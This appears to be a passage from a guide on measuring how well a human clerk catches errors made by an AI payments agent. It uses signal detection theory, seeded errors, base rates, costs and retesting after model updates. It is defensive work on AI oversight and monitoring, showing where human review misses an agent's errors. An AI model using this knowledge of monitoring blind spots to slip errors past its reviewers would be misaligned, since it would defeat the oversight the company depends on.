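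Langer, Baum and Schlicker also apply the theory to unfair outputs. The company must choose a standard of fairness before it can count these errors. A recruiter might reasonably reject a ranking under one standard and accept it under another, so his detection rate would depend on the standard chosen. Langer and his colleagues group the factors that affect sensitivity and bias into features of the task, the system and the person. Showing two invoices side by side should raise the clerk's sensitivity, while a Friday deadline may only make her less willing to reject anything.

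### What the result means when errors are rare

The clerk caught 20 of the 50 seeded errors, which gives an estimated detection rate of 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 28 to 54 per cent. The test therefore shows that she misses many errors, but not exactly how many. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many seeded errors.

Suppose she reviews 1,000 real payments, of which 20 are wrong, and performs as she did in the test. She catches 8 of the wrong payments and lets 12 through. She also rejects 49 of the 980 correct payments, so only about one in seven of her 57 rejections is right. If the agent improves and makes only 2 errors per 1,000 payments, she catches 0.8 on average and still rejects about 50 correct payments. Fewer than one in 50 of her rejections is then right, although her skill has not changed.

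How strict she should be depends on these numbers and on costs. Suppose a missed error costs €2,000 on average and a false alarm costs €20. The expected cost per 1,000 payments, leaving out the reviewer's time, is:

| Reviewer | With 20 errors | With 2 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €40,000 | €4,000 |
| The clerk (catches 40%, rejects 5%) | €25,000 | €3,400 |
| Her stricter colleague (catches 71%, rejects 20%) | €15,500 | €5,200 |

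The stricter colleague saves the company the most money when there are 20 errors, but when there are only 2, he costs it more than having no reviewer.

Signal detection theory gives a formula for the best threshold. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is

(correct payments ÷ wrong payments) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

With 20 errors the result is 49 × 0.01, or about 0.5, so the reviewer should reject a payment even when the evidence is only half as likely to come from a wrong payment as from a correct one. With 2 errors the result is about 5, so the reviewer should reject a payment only when the evidence is at least about five times as likely to come from a wrong payment as from a correct one. The average cost can be low even when a rare loss would be disastrous, so a company that could not survive its largest possible loss should not rely on this formula alone.

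### Why tests can overstate detection

In the test above, one payment in five was wrong. At work the rate may be one in 50 or one in 500, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) cites an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing one fell from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent. Caruso, Fox and colleagues note in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (2026) that targets are present in well under 1 per cent of cases in cancer screening and airport baggage checks.

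*Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* (2015) attributes the effect mainly to a shift in people's threshold, and much less to a change in sensitivity. The clerk may therefore still be able to recognise a wrong payment, but need more evidence before rejecting it. Suppose she rejects 5 per cent of correct payments in the test but only 1 per cent at work. With the same d′ of 1.4, she would catch about 40 per cent of errors in the test but only about 18 per cent at work. The company can look for this shift by checking whether she rejects correct payments less often at work than in the test, even if it doesn't know how many real errors she misses.

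Rare seeds are more realistic, but they take longer to produce a result. If the department adds five seeds to its 200 invoices each month, it needs ten months to collect 50 decisions, and the provider may replace the model before then. Testing several clerks at once is quicker, but it measures the team's performance rather than any one clerk's.

Seeding can also change the behaviour it measures. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. If a company tests its clerk for a month and then stops, her detection rate may fall again. Occasional seeds throughout the year would keep test conditions similar to those of the job. Adding known cases is not always the best use of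 reviewers' time, though. In a breast screening experiment, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016), adding them did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

People may also try harder when they know someone is watching. A company can follow Anthropic's example and hide only the details, by telling staff that it seeds errors throughout the year without saying when or which kind. Keeping the whole programme secret would avoid some of this bias, but it could damage the trust staff need to report their own mistakes.

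### New kinds of task and new models

Staff will also give a general-purpose agent tasks that the test did not include. A clerk who reliably spots duplicate payments may not notice when the agent has conceded too much in a dispute with a supplier. The company can keep a list of the kinds of task it has tested and compare it each week with what staff have asked the agent to do. Grouping tasks by the tools and data they use, and by whether anyone can reverse the result, would help the company notice when a task with a familiar name is of a new kind.

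For each new kind of task, an expert could work through the first 20 cases from the original documents, without relying on the agent's account. A random sample of all the agent's work might include none of these cases. Even if the expert finds no errors in the 20 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would take about 300 cases without an error. Until then, the company can restrict the new task to small amounts and reversible actions. Any errors the expert finds can become seeds for the next test.

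Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat a test, for instance after a system update or a change of staff. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, provide a way to decide. They treat an agent as a combination of a model, the software around it, the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that gives it authority. A change in any of these can affect which errors occur or who is there to catch them. The company should therefore retest whenever it changes the model, gives the agent a new tool, redesigns the review screen or replaces the clerk.

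Oversight needs to be tested again even when an update improves the model. Suppose an update cuts the agent's errors from 20 to 12 per 1,000 payments, but the remaining ones are subtler and the clerk's detection rate falls from 40 to 10 per cent. About 11 errors now get through, compared with 12 before, so a 40 per cent drop in the agent's errors spares the company only about 10 per cent of the errors it used to suffer.

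A full test after every update would be expensive. The company could first run the new model on a stored set of old invoices, including reissued ones, without giving it access to the bank. If the model makes the same kinds of error as before, a small seeded test may be enough. If it makes new kinds, the old detection rate no longer applies, and the clerk should review more cases until the company has measured a new one. This plan works only if the provider announces updates or lets the company stay on a fixed version for a while.

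### Confidence, activity and detection

*Looks Fine to Me* distinguishes perceived, behavioural and effective oversight. For the clerk, perceived oversight is how carefully she thinks she checked. Behavioural oversight is what the software can log, such as opening both invoices and spending four minutes on them. Effective oversight means her checking could reveal the error. Only effective oversight directly protects the company, and it is the hardest of the three to observe in ordinary work.

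The three can diverge. The programmers in that experiment were usually confident when they missed silent errors, and the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested raised confidence without meaningfully improving accuracy. Activity can be misleading too. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described long exchanges with an agent that consisted mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever had not worked. In a log, that person would look more active than someone who read the code carefully without typing.

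Confidence and activity are still worth recording because they help explain a poor detection rate. If the clerk misses seeded errors after opening only one document, she may need more time or fewer payments. If she opens everything and still misses them, the screen may lack the evidence she needs, or she may not know how to interpret it. If she notices the errors but releases the payments anyway, the company should look at her authority and targets.

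### What to do when the test fails

The clerk fails on the results above, because she caught 40 per cent of the seeded errors and the pass mark was 80. The company would want her to catch at least 46 out of 50 to be reasonably sure that her true rate was above 80 per cent.

The company could first narrow the task. If the reviewer catches duplicate bills for goods but misses them for services, which leave no delivery record, the agent could handle only bills for goods. The company could also remove permissions, for example by letting the agent match invoices but not prepare payments, so that a matching error would do no harm until somebody acted on it.

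Automated checks can help with known kinds of error, but even a check that caught all of them would miss other kinds. In the simulation of food assistance payments, when the AI flagged every error it could detect, reviewing only the flagged cases brought 21 jurisdictions to their target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in cases the AI has not flagged, raised the number to 27. The company should test the clerk again after adding a check, because she may become less careful once she knows that software has already checked the work.

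The company should not deploy the agent for a task if the combined oversight still fails and a missed error could cause serious, irreversible harm. The same applies if the company cannot build a meaningful test because nobody can reliably tell a good result from a bad one. Zhu and Cai propose expanding what an agent may do only where there is evidence of, among other things, failure detection, safe recovery and human control. They offer this as a heuristic, not a certified score, and warn that a takeover button does not prove that humans have control.

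In the accounts department, the clerk and the ledger search together caught 34 of the 50 errors, or 68 per cent, which is still below the pass mark. The agent can keep matching invoices, but the clerk should prepare the payments herself until a better check or screen passes the test.
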